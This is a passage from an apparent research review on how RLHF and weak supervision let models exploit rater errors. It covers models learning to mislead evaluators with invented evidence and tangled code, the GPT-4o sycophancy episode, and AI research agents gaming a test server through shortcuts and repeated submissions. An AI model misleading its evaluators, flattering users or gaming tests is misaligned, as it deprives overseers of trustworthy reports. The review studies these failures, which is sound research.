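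Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on each task. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For APPS, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. Agreement between the rule and human verdicts was about as high as agreement among the evaluators.

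They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the models' outputs. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
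|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first setting, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, the figures imply that evaluators also approved fewer of its correct answers.

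These changes affect how much extra raters can help. Suppose five raters vote independently on each wrong answer and all wrong answers are equally convincing. If each rater approves 41% of them, the majority approves about 33%. If each approves 65%, the majority approves about 77%. Once each rater is more likely than not to approve a wrong answer, adding raters makes the majority more likely to approve it. Real raters are also not independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, which checks of rater agreement would miss.

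Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The evaluators did not put less effort into the later outputs, since the readers used their full three minutes and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators got worse, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. In the most useful check, the training rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy then improved, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose much less. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore caused most of the harm.

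The outputs suggest how the models got evaluators to accept wrong answers. On QuALITY, the trained model invented more believable evidence and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier model sometimes defended one choice and then the other. On APPS, the trained model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the earlier model's program, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier program failed the first of them.

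*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025) disputes Wen and colleagues' conclusion, which therefore needs independent replication. Their experiment also does not show that the models knew their answers were wrong. A probe that had detected planted sabotage in another model almost perfectly did little better than guessing on these models' outputs. The models may have had no hidden knowledge to detect, like students that represent only the error rule, or the probe may have failed for another reason.

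### How optimisation finds blind spots

In ordinary weak-to-strong training, the supervisor finishes labelling before the student starts learning, so the student cannot cause new labelling mistakes. In RLHF, the reward model scores what the chatbot writes during training, so training changes which of the rater's mistakes matter.

Suppose a question is too hard for the chatbot and all its answers are wrong. The rater catches 90% of wrong answers, so a single answer has a 10% chance of approval. If the chatbot writes 16 different answers and a rater with the same blind spots picks the best, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. The rater is just as careful, but selection favours the wrong answers that the rater misses. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many steps, because it makes approved answers more common.

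A student needs much less insight to learn to exploit a rater's errors through RLHF than to copy them from labels. To reproduce a code reviewer's blind spot from a fixed dataset, it must work out which kinds of security hole the reviewer overlooks. Under RLHF, it only has to write code with that kind of hole occasionally, and training reinforces the code when the reviewer approves it. The student can therefore find an error by trial and error even if the error would be hard to simulate.

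Raters' random slips should do less harm, because the reward model can average them out. But the reward model will also have flaws of its own, which optimisation can find because they are stable. People would usually notice if training exploited one of these, for example if a summary scored well but was nearly unreadable. They are much less likely to notice when training exploits a weakness that the reward model inherited from them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model's wrong programs passed tests that the evaluators had written themselves and that the model had never seen in training.

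This also complicates the rate-matched comparison. Researchers can give two reward models the same error rate on the chatbot's original replies, but the rates may diverge as soon as the replies change. During training, researchers would have to remeasure the share of wrong answers each model approves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

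OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

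Several checks failed to stop the release:

- Automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style.
- OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

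OpenAI went with the good results despite the testers' unease. The user trial was a weak check on this problem because, like the new reward signal, it measured whether users liked the model. It would therefore miss the same errors, just as a validation set labelled by the supervisor that labelled the training data would.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early-testing phase and give hands-on testing more weight. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in training.

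The episode shows that a commercial developer's normal checks can miss a supervisor-favouring error, even one that the developer had already discussed. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the updated model would have flattered users without the thumbs signal, or whether the signal would have done harm without the other changes. A controlled test would retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

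The case also provides little evidence about the kind of persuasion Wen and colleagues studied, because users and staff recognised the flattery within days. A model that had become better at making wrong answers look right might have produced the same good trial results without drawing complaints.

### Do raters reward agreement when it is wrong?

A reply should agree with a user who is right, so counting every agreeing reply overstates inappropriate agreement. In the Meta-led study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. On 299 test cases, the model's judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of three human judges 92% of the time.

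They applied this grader to three sets of human preferences. HH-RLHF comes from crowd workers acting as users, Chatbot Arena from the site's real users, and Community Alignment from raters in five countries. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | How often the more agreeable reply won, when the two differed |
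|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The figure for HH-RLHF is close to what Sharma and colleagues found in the same data, where a feature shifted a reply's chance of being preferred by at most about six points from 50%. The two studies differ mainly in how they interpret the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it was often strongest when the user was right. In HH-RLHF, preferred replies were more agreeable by 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. They argue that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

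Chatbot Arena fits this reading less well. Its users favoured agreement by 14.2 points for valid factual claims and by 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement was wrong. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred less agreement with those invalid claims, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on who the raters are and what the researchers ask them to judge. A developer could therefore reduce the error by choosing different raters and instructions.

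Users' valid claims can also cause problems in training. When the user is right, "agree with the user" and "tell the truth" earn the same reward, so the student cannot learn from the ratings which rule to follow. The easy cases used to train Christiano and colleagues' reporter are ambiguous in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of correct users could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

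Two of their other experiments did not involve human raters. In one, they trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down those values. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. In the other experiment, they gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points without any further training.

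### When sycophancy enters training

Developers usually pretrain a chatbot to predict text, then fine-tune it on example replies, and only then train it on human ratings. If sycophancy appeared mainly in the last stage, raters would be the likely cause.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Three tests measured whether a model abandons correct answers when a user argues back, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models already had at least 92% of their post-preference-training score after the fine-tuning that came before it.

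The timing of the rise varied by test. On the advice test, pretrained models scored 41% to 53% on average across its measures, and 75% to 84% after fine-tuning. On the opinion test, the largest rise for one model, OLMo 3, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check, so human raters cannot have caused it directly.

They also used the models' activations to score how sycophantic the training data was. The fine-tuning data was about as sycophantic per example as the preference data, and it had 7 to 43 times as many examples. But human raters may still have had an indirect influence, because more capable chatbots, themselves trained on human preferences, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues could not trace this influence. If it occurred, the raters' error passed through another model before it reached the student, as the planted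 preference for harmful replies did in the CW-PO experiments.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain some of the disagreement about timing by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt contained someone's claim about the answer, and in the other, the user objected after the model answered.

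Every pretrained model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable source's. When faced with a bare objection, however, pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training dropped its answers more often than its pretrained version did. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up answers they had been sure of nearly as often as ones they had barely preferred, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

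Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can be misleading. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its own confidence. Further training usually makes models more confident, so a chatbot may change its answer less often than its pretrained version even if it gives the user's claim the same weight.

Results also depend on test design. When the user argued back in Yang, Zehr and colleagues' test, pretrained models gave up between 59% and 78% of their correct answers. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the user kept pressing through four stages, including a justification and a citation, which is much more pressure than a bare objection. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises SycEval, the benchmark behind the test, because its script changes the timing and strength of the user's objections together. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues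 (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five different definitions of sycophancy in the research, and none of the studies they reviewed asked people how the replies came across.

Current evidence therefore supports a smaller role for raters than the early work suggested, at least in open models of up to 8 billion parameters. How much raters contribute in the largest commercial models is still unclear, because their developers don't publish the intermediate versions or the data.

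### People and models as supervisors

Raters' preference for agreement is probably among the easiest errors for a student to simulate. The rule is short, the user's opinion is often in the prompt, and pretraining has already taught the model to take account of who believes what. Yao and colleagues' pretrained models did this before they had seen any ratings. A weak model's mistakes are usually harder to copy, because pretraining does not prepare a student to predict a small model's answers.

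Persuasion is harder to simulate than agreement, because the student would need to predict which faults a particular reader will miss in three minutes. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that optimisation can find such faults even if the student cannot predict them.

Model supervisors also have supervisor-favouring errors. For example, Goel and colleagues found that their model judges favoured models similar to themselves. People would be more likely to notice this bias than flattery aimed at themselves, provided they checked the answers and did not make the same mistakes. A model that replaces human raters may also have learned their preference for agreement, in which case the switch would not remove the error.

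No published experiment appears to have compared people and a weak model as supervisors of the same student, on the same task and with the same error rate. Nor does any appear to have compared optimising a chatbot against raters' real mistakes with optimising it against an equal number of random ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* comes closest to varying the supervisor, but its suggestible evaluator was simulated. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill, and they set only one time limit for each task. They could repeat the QuALITY experiment with limits of three, ten and thirty minutes, collecting the training judgements under the same limits. If more time lets evaluators catch the errors they now miss, the share of wrong answers they approve after RLHF should fall steeply. If the model instead learns to make subtler errors, that share should fall much less than it does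 for the model before RLHF.

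## Training methods meant to resist patterned errors

A student trained only to match its labels will eventually copy any error rule it can learn. Preventing this requires other evidence about the right answers. The confidence loss gets that evidence from the student's own predictions, retraining on high-confidence items from the student's confidence, and intermediate models from a better supervisor. Newer methods use other sources, and most of them work worst when the student can easily predict the error rule.

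### A search by AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better training methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. In the main task, the models chose the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning, on this task, four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23.

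Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the task for five days. Each started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data, and shared its results with the others. The agents could submit predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR. After 800 combined hours of work, costing about $18,000, the best PGR was 0.97.

That figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked. Some trained the same method from many random starting points, kept whichever model scored best, and used it to train the next one. The researchers acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set.

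Applying the methods to new tasks is a fairer test. The researchers used two methods found on the chat task to judge maths solutions and computer code, adjusting only the methods' settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the most effective method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result on code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers before any training, which were much less accurate on code.

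The supervisor in this study made ordinary model errors. Nobody planted a rule for its errors or scored the students separately on items that would reveal one. A PGR of 0.97 means that few mistakes could have been copied on that test set, but it does not show how the method would handle labels whose errors follow a stronger pattern.

### Shortcuts in the test data

The agents also found ways to score well without using the supervisor or the student's knowledge of the task. On maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent had the student always choose it. On code, an agent grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Other agents ran the code against tests, or found correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected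 such tricks.

A feature that happens to correlate with the labels creates the same problem as an error rule. Suppose two models each wrote half of the code solutions, and 80% of the first model's solutions work but only 20% of the second's do. A rule that passes everything by the first model and fails everything by the second is right 80% of the time without checking the code. Its mistakes are systematic, because it passes every faulty solution by the first model and fails every working one by the second.

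A supervisor's error rule lowers the student's PGR because it contradicts the correct answers, whereas a shortcut raises PGR because it matches most of them. Harder test questions did not expose the shortcuts either, because the same patterns held there. The researchers had tried to prevent shortcuts by balancing correct and incorrect code at every difficulty level and collecting solutions from many models, but they predicted none of the ones the agents found. People who try to list a supervisor's likely error rules in advance could also miss some.

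### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

EM Posterior, one of the agents' methods, treats the supervisor as a noisy channel that passes on the true answer with some errors, and lets the error rate vary from item to item. It had a PGR of 0.78.

1. The untrained student compares the two replies several times, with different prompts and with the replies in both orders. Its average preference gives a prior probability that reply A is better.
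2. For each item, the method records four features: the supervisor's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. It estimates from these features how likely the supervisor is to choose A when A is better, and when B is better. It picks the estimates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
4. It combines the prior, the weak label and the estimated error rates by Bayes' rule to get a new probability that A is better.
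5. It trains the student on these probabilities, then uses the student's predictions to repeat steps 3 and 4. It does this twice.

The method can therefore overrule a weak label when the student had a clear opinion before training and the supervisor seems unreliable on that kind of item. Consider the grader who marks short essays perfectly and fails every long one. Half of all essays are sound. She passes 40% of the sound ones, all of them short, and none of the unsound ones. Suppose that she fails a long essay that the student considers 80% likely to be sound. The result depends on how the channel describes her errors:

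| Description of her errors | Chance that she fails a sound essay | Chance that she fails an unsound essay | Probability that this essay is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is always right | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One error rate for all essays | 60% | 100% | 71% |
| A separate error rate for long essays | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, her label carries no information, so the student's estimate does not change. But the method can estimate a separate rate for long essays only if its features distinguish them, and length is not one of the four. Her confidence would not distinguish them either if she were equally sure about long and short essays. With a single rate for all essays, the method would still reject her label on this essay, but it would also reject her label on a short essay that the student wrongly rated 80% likely to be sound.

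The method also has to estimate the error rates without any correct answers. Her labels would be identical if every long essay really were unsound and she were always right. Unlabelled data cannot distinguish these two cases, as in Li and Cai's example of two situations that look the same, so the method relies on the student's prior. If the student is also biased against long essays, it learns the error rule.

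One of the four features, whether the two models agree, depends on the weak label that the channel is supposed to predict, so the calculation does not strictly follow Bayes' rule.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and a dataset of preferences for helpful replies. Their best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the untrained model's prior preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model only for a one-word choice between A and B, and suspect that a better way of asking would help. Anthropic describes the method it tested on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, although this method's PGR on the original task was well below 0.97.

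### Keeping the labels that the student can predict

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, borrows its name from overlap density, an idea from Shin, Cooper and Sala's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024). They distinguish easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. The supervisor labels an item reliably if it contains an easy pattern. If the item also contains a hard pattern, the student can learn that pattern from the supervisor's label and then apply it to items the supervisor cannot handle. Overlap density is the share of items that contain both kinds of pattern.

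This explanation assumes that the supervisor makes far fewer mistakes on items with an easy pattern than on others. A systematic error can make this false. The grader who dislikes length is confidently wrong about many long essays that are easy to recognize as sound, so the student would learn the grader's error from them.

The agent's version selects data differently. It takes the student's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each item inside the untrained model, and scores every weak label in four ways:

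- whether a simple classifier, trained on other items, can predict the label from the embedding
- whether items with similar embeddings have the same label
- whether the item has many close neighbours
- whether the supervisor is moderately confident, ideally giving its answer a probability of about 0.89

It then keeps the half of the data with the highest combined scores, balances the two answers and trains the student on the remaining weak labels.

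The test works well against random errors. If a grader ticks the wrong box by accident, the classifier predicts the other label and most of the essay's neighbours have it, so the mistake gets a low score. But a systematic error that shows in the embeddings gets a high score. If a grader wrongly fails long essays, for example, the classifier can predict that a long essay will fail, and its neighbours, which are probably also long, have failed too.

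Suppose a grader marks 1,000 essays, wrongly fails all 100 that are long and sound, and makes 200 random errors on the rest. A perfect version of this filter would remove the 200 random errors and keep the other 800 labels. The share of wrong labels would fall from 30% to 12.5%, and the student's overall accuracy would probably rise. But the wrongly failed essays would make up 12.5% of the training data instead of 10%, and no random errors would be left to hide the pattern.

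Selection can also make an error rule fit the data better. Suppose the grader whose only mistake is to fail every long essay marks 1,000 essays. Of these, 600 are long, and half of the long ones deserve to pass. She passes 200 essays, all short. If the filter keeps these 200 passes and 200 of the fails, it may choose only long essays for the fails, because their labels are the easiest to predict. The rule "pass the short essays" matched 80% of her original labels but would match all 400 of the selected ones. The intended rule would improve less, from 70% to about 75%.

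The preference for moderate confidence could counteract this. The agent's notes on the method describe very confident labels as a sign of a shortcut. If the grader were 99% sure about long essays and less sure about short ones, this score would push long essays down the ranking. But this works only if the supervisor is most confident where it follows an error rule. Wrong labels that the supervisor gave a probability of 0.89 would get the best possible score.

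In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), neural networks trained to classify images fitted people's labelling mistakes more readily than synthetic mistakes at the same error rate. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) reports that networks also fitted errors that depend on an image's features more readily than errors that depend only on its category. Both studies examined how networks fit their training examples, whereas the agent's filter tests whether a classifier can predict labels it has not seen. They still suggest that such a filter would keep more human mistakes than random ones.

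If the filter favours predictable mistakes, its PGR of 0.75 suggests that most of the small model's errors were hard to predict from the student's embeddings. Burns and colleagues suggested something similar to explain why larger students copied fewer mistakes. In that case, the result would depend on this pair of models.

Three other methods that the agents found take their evidence from elsewhere:

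| Method | PGR | Which labels it trusts | Effect on an easily predicted error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Those that agree with a CCS probe on the student's activations | Rejects the errors if the probe tracks the truth, keeps them if it tracks the same feature as the supervisor |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Those the supervisor is most confident about, which the student learns first | Teaches the rule early if the supervisor is confidently wrong |
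| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Those on which the student's loss falls most during training | Keeps the rule, because the student learns it quickly |

The CCS probe method is the most promising against patterned errors because the probe does not learn from the weak labels. The method uses those labels to decide which end of the probe's scale means "better" and to find items on which the probe and the supervisor agree. The student then trains briefly on the weak labels, mostly for those items, before a final stage without labels. However, the probe finds whichever consistent feature is prominent, as Farquhar and colleagues showed with Alice's opinions.

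### Learning from known answers which labels to trust

*Trust Functions* (2026) uses correct answers from a different dataset to decide which weak labels to keep. The supervisor answers questions from that dataset, and the researchers train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict whether each answer is right. The network's input is the supervisor's last-layer activations at the end of its answer. The trust function then scores every weak label on the new data, where the correct answers are unknown, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

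The researchers compared this with training on randomly chosen weak labels and on the same number of correct labels. All the figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly:

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
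| General knowledge, multiple choice | Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-1.7B (4.3) | Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

For each method, the researchers report the student's improvement over its untrained performance as a share of the improvement it gets from correct labels. PGR measures improvement over the supervisor instead, so it is less strict when the untrained student is already better than its supervisor. In the first row, the student's PGR was 0.81 before any training and 0.83 after training on random weak labels, but those labels recovered only 12% of the improvement from correct labels. The trust function recovered 96%.

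On chess, the Qwen3 student did better when trained on trusted labels than on correct ones. Removing mistakes cannot fully explain this, since the correct labels contain fewer mistakes than the trusted ones. The trust function chose easier puzzles, but random puzzles of the same difficulty helped only the smaller students. When the supervisor's move differed from the dataset's answer, a chess engine often rated the supervisor's move higher. Replacing those moves with the dataset's answers slightly lowered the students' accuracy.

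A trust function needs many known answers to work well. In a chess test, the researchers measured how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, using the AUC score from the medical-image study:

| Labelled examples | AUC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 |

The known answers can come from a different dataset if the format stays the same. A trust function trained on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had an average AUC of 0.92 on five other multiple-choice datasets, ranging from 0.76 on SocialIQA, which tests social common sense, to almost 1 on OpenBookQA. Qwen3-0.6B may have seen some of these public questions during pretraining, which could make its correct answers easier to recognise. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing.

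A trust function should handle a systematic error better than a random one. Nothing in the essay predicts the careless grader's slip, so no network could detect it. The other grader's dislike of length is predictable, so a network trained on enough long essays with known marks could learn that her fails on long essays are often wrong. The essays with known marks must include the kind she misjudges, because if they are all short, the training data will contain none of her mistakes.

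A filter that removed every wrong label would still not teach the student to pass long essays. The grader never passes a long essay, so the only correct labels on long essays are fails. The remaining labels therefore fit both "pass the sound essays" and "pass the essays that are sound and short". As in easy-to-hard generalization, which rule the student learns then depends on its tendencies before training. A method that replaces wrong labels, like the noisy channel, can give some long essays a pass, which fits only the first rule.

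The researchers set the number of labels to keep on the multiple-choice tasks by counting how many of the supervisor's answers were correct, which a developer could not do. They also describe a more practical procedure, which checks a small sample of the new data and keeps as many labels as possible while an upper limit on their error rate stays below a target. The limit is:

upper limit = measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

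Here n is the number of checked labels above the trust threshold and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. If the measured error rate is 5%, the target is 10% and δ is 0.05, the developer needs about 600 checked labels. This limits the total number of mistakes but not their pattern, so all the remaining errors could still fall on long, sound essays.

### Training without a supervisor's labels

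Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the supervisor's labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label the data itself and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It looks for the set of labels that maximises:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. It is the sum, over all items, of the log probability that the model gives to the item's label. Inconsistencies are pairs of labels that cannot both be right, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both marked correct. Without the inconsistency term, the method could get a high score by giving every item the same label. The setting α controls the balance between the two terms.

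There are too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so the method searches step by step. It starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an item, has the model label it based on the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score rises. Occasionally it also keeps one that lowers the score, which helps the search escape early mistakes.

| Task | ICM | Training on other labels | CCS |
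|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) | 53.0% |

The method was also about 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, the same as training on correct labels, while human judges were 60% accurate. For a larger test, the researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies with Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on the labels and used that model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so it may have shared some of either assistant's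 preferences.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also ran a rate-matched comparison, randomly flipping some correct labels until the set was as accurate as ICM's. When they used each set as examples in a prompt, ICM's labels gave substantially better results. In the probe experiment by Burns and colleagues, by contrast, random errors did less harm than patterned ones. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, many of ICM's mistakes would fall on items that the model would have got wrong anyway, so the model would learn little new from them. Such mistakes may be less harmful than random ones, but ICM has no way to correct them.

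Removing the supervisor removes any error rule that comes only from its labels. The grader's dislike of long essays cannot influence a student that never sees her marks. But the student then has only the wording of the task to work out which concept she was supposed to convey. The researchers showed this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better, without mentioning the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

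A concept that is too salient can also cause errors. As an invented example, suppose a model labels 100 political statements as true or false. If it labels them by truth, it can predict each label from the others with a probability of 0.8, so the mutual predictability is 100 × ln 0.8, or about −22. If it labels them by political leaning, the probability is 0.95 and the total is about −5. ICM would choose the political labels, which also pass the consistency check because a statement and its opposite usually lean in opposite directions. Canavan and colleagues found this kind of failure in related methods, which often followed political leaning or a professor's opinion when prompted about truth.

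This matters most for supervisor-favouring errors. If a model has learned from human writing that people like to hear agreement, it may readily take "the better reply" to mean "the reply that agrees with the user". Training without raters would not remove that idea. Wen, Ankner and colleagues say that people would still need to check whether the model had understood the task as intended.

### Clean labels, good priors and known errors

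Developers can also use several weak supervisors and have the student learn during training how much weight to give each. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), weak supervision worked much less well on data unlike the supervisors' training data, and some students became worse than their supervisors. The paper's method, RAVEN, learns the weights in this way, and it usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one that was. The weighting would not filter out an error rule that all the supervisors share.

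| Method | Would an easily predicted error rule get through? | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy channel | Yes, if the student shares the error or has no clear opinion | A good prior, and features that mark the affected items |
| Overlap density | Yes, and the filter may favour it | Supervisor errors that look random to the student |
| Trust function | Mostly not, if the known answers cover the affected items | Thousands of clean labels in the same format |
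| ICM | Not through labels, but a salient feature could have the same effect | A prior in which the intended concept is the most coherent |
| Weighting several supervisors | Yes, if they all share it | Supervisors that make different mistakes |

Several of these methods depend on the student's prior, which is hard to check in advance. The agents' methods lost much or all of their value on code and on Claude Sonnet 4, and in two of those cases the researchers attributed this to the untrained student's weak prior. A developer without correct answers to test against would not have noticed the drop.

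Clean labels make that check possible. Li and Cai calculated how many a developer needs for linear students. If the developer uses n clean labels to find the best weighted combination of m candidate students, the expected extra squared error is at most v²(m − 1)/n, where v² bounds the average squared size of the labels. With labels of +1 and −1, v² is 1, so 100 clean labels and five candidates give an expected extra squared error of at most 0.04. This bound does not depend on the student's size, but no weighting can remove an error that every candidate has learned.

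Clean labels are more useful when the developer knows which error to look for. If long, sound essays make up 10% of the data, 100 randomly chosen clean labels will include only about ten of them. A developer who suspects that the grader dislikes length could instead have examiners re-mark 100 of the long essays the grader failed. This would show, to within about ten percentage points, how often those fails are wrong, and the essays that passed on re-marking would give the student its first evidence that a long essay can be sound.
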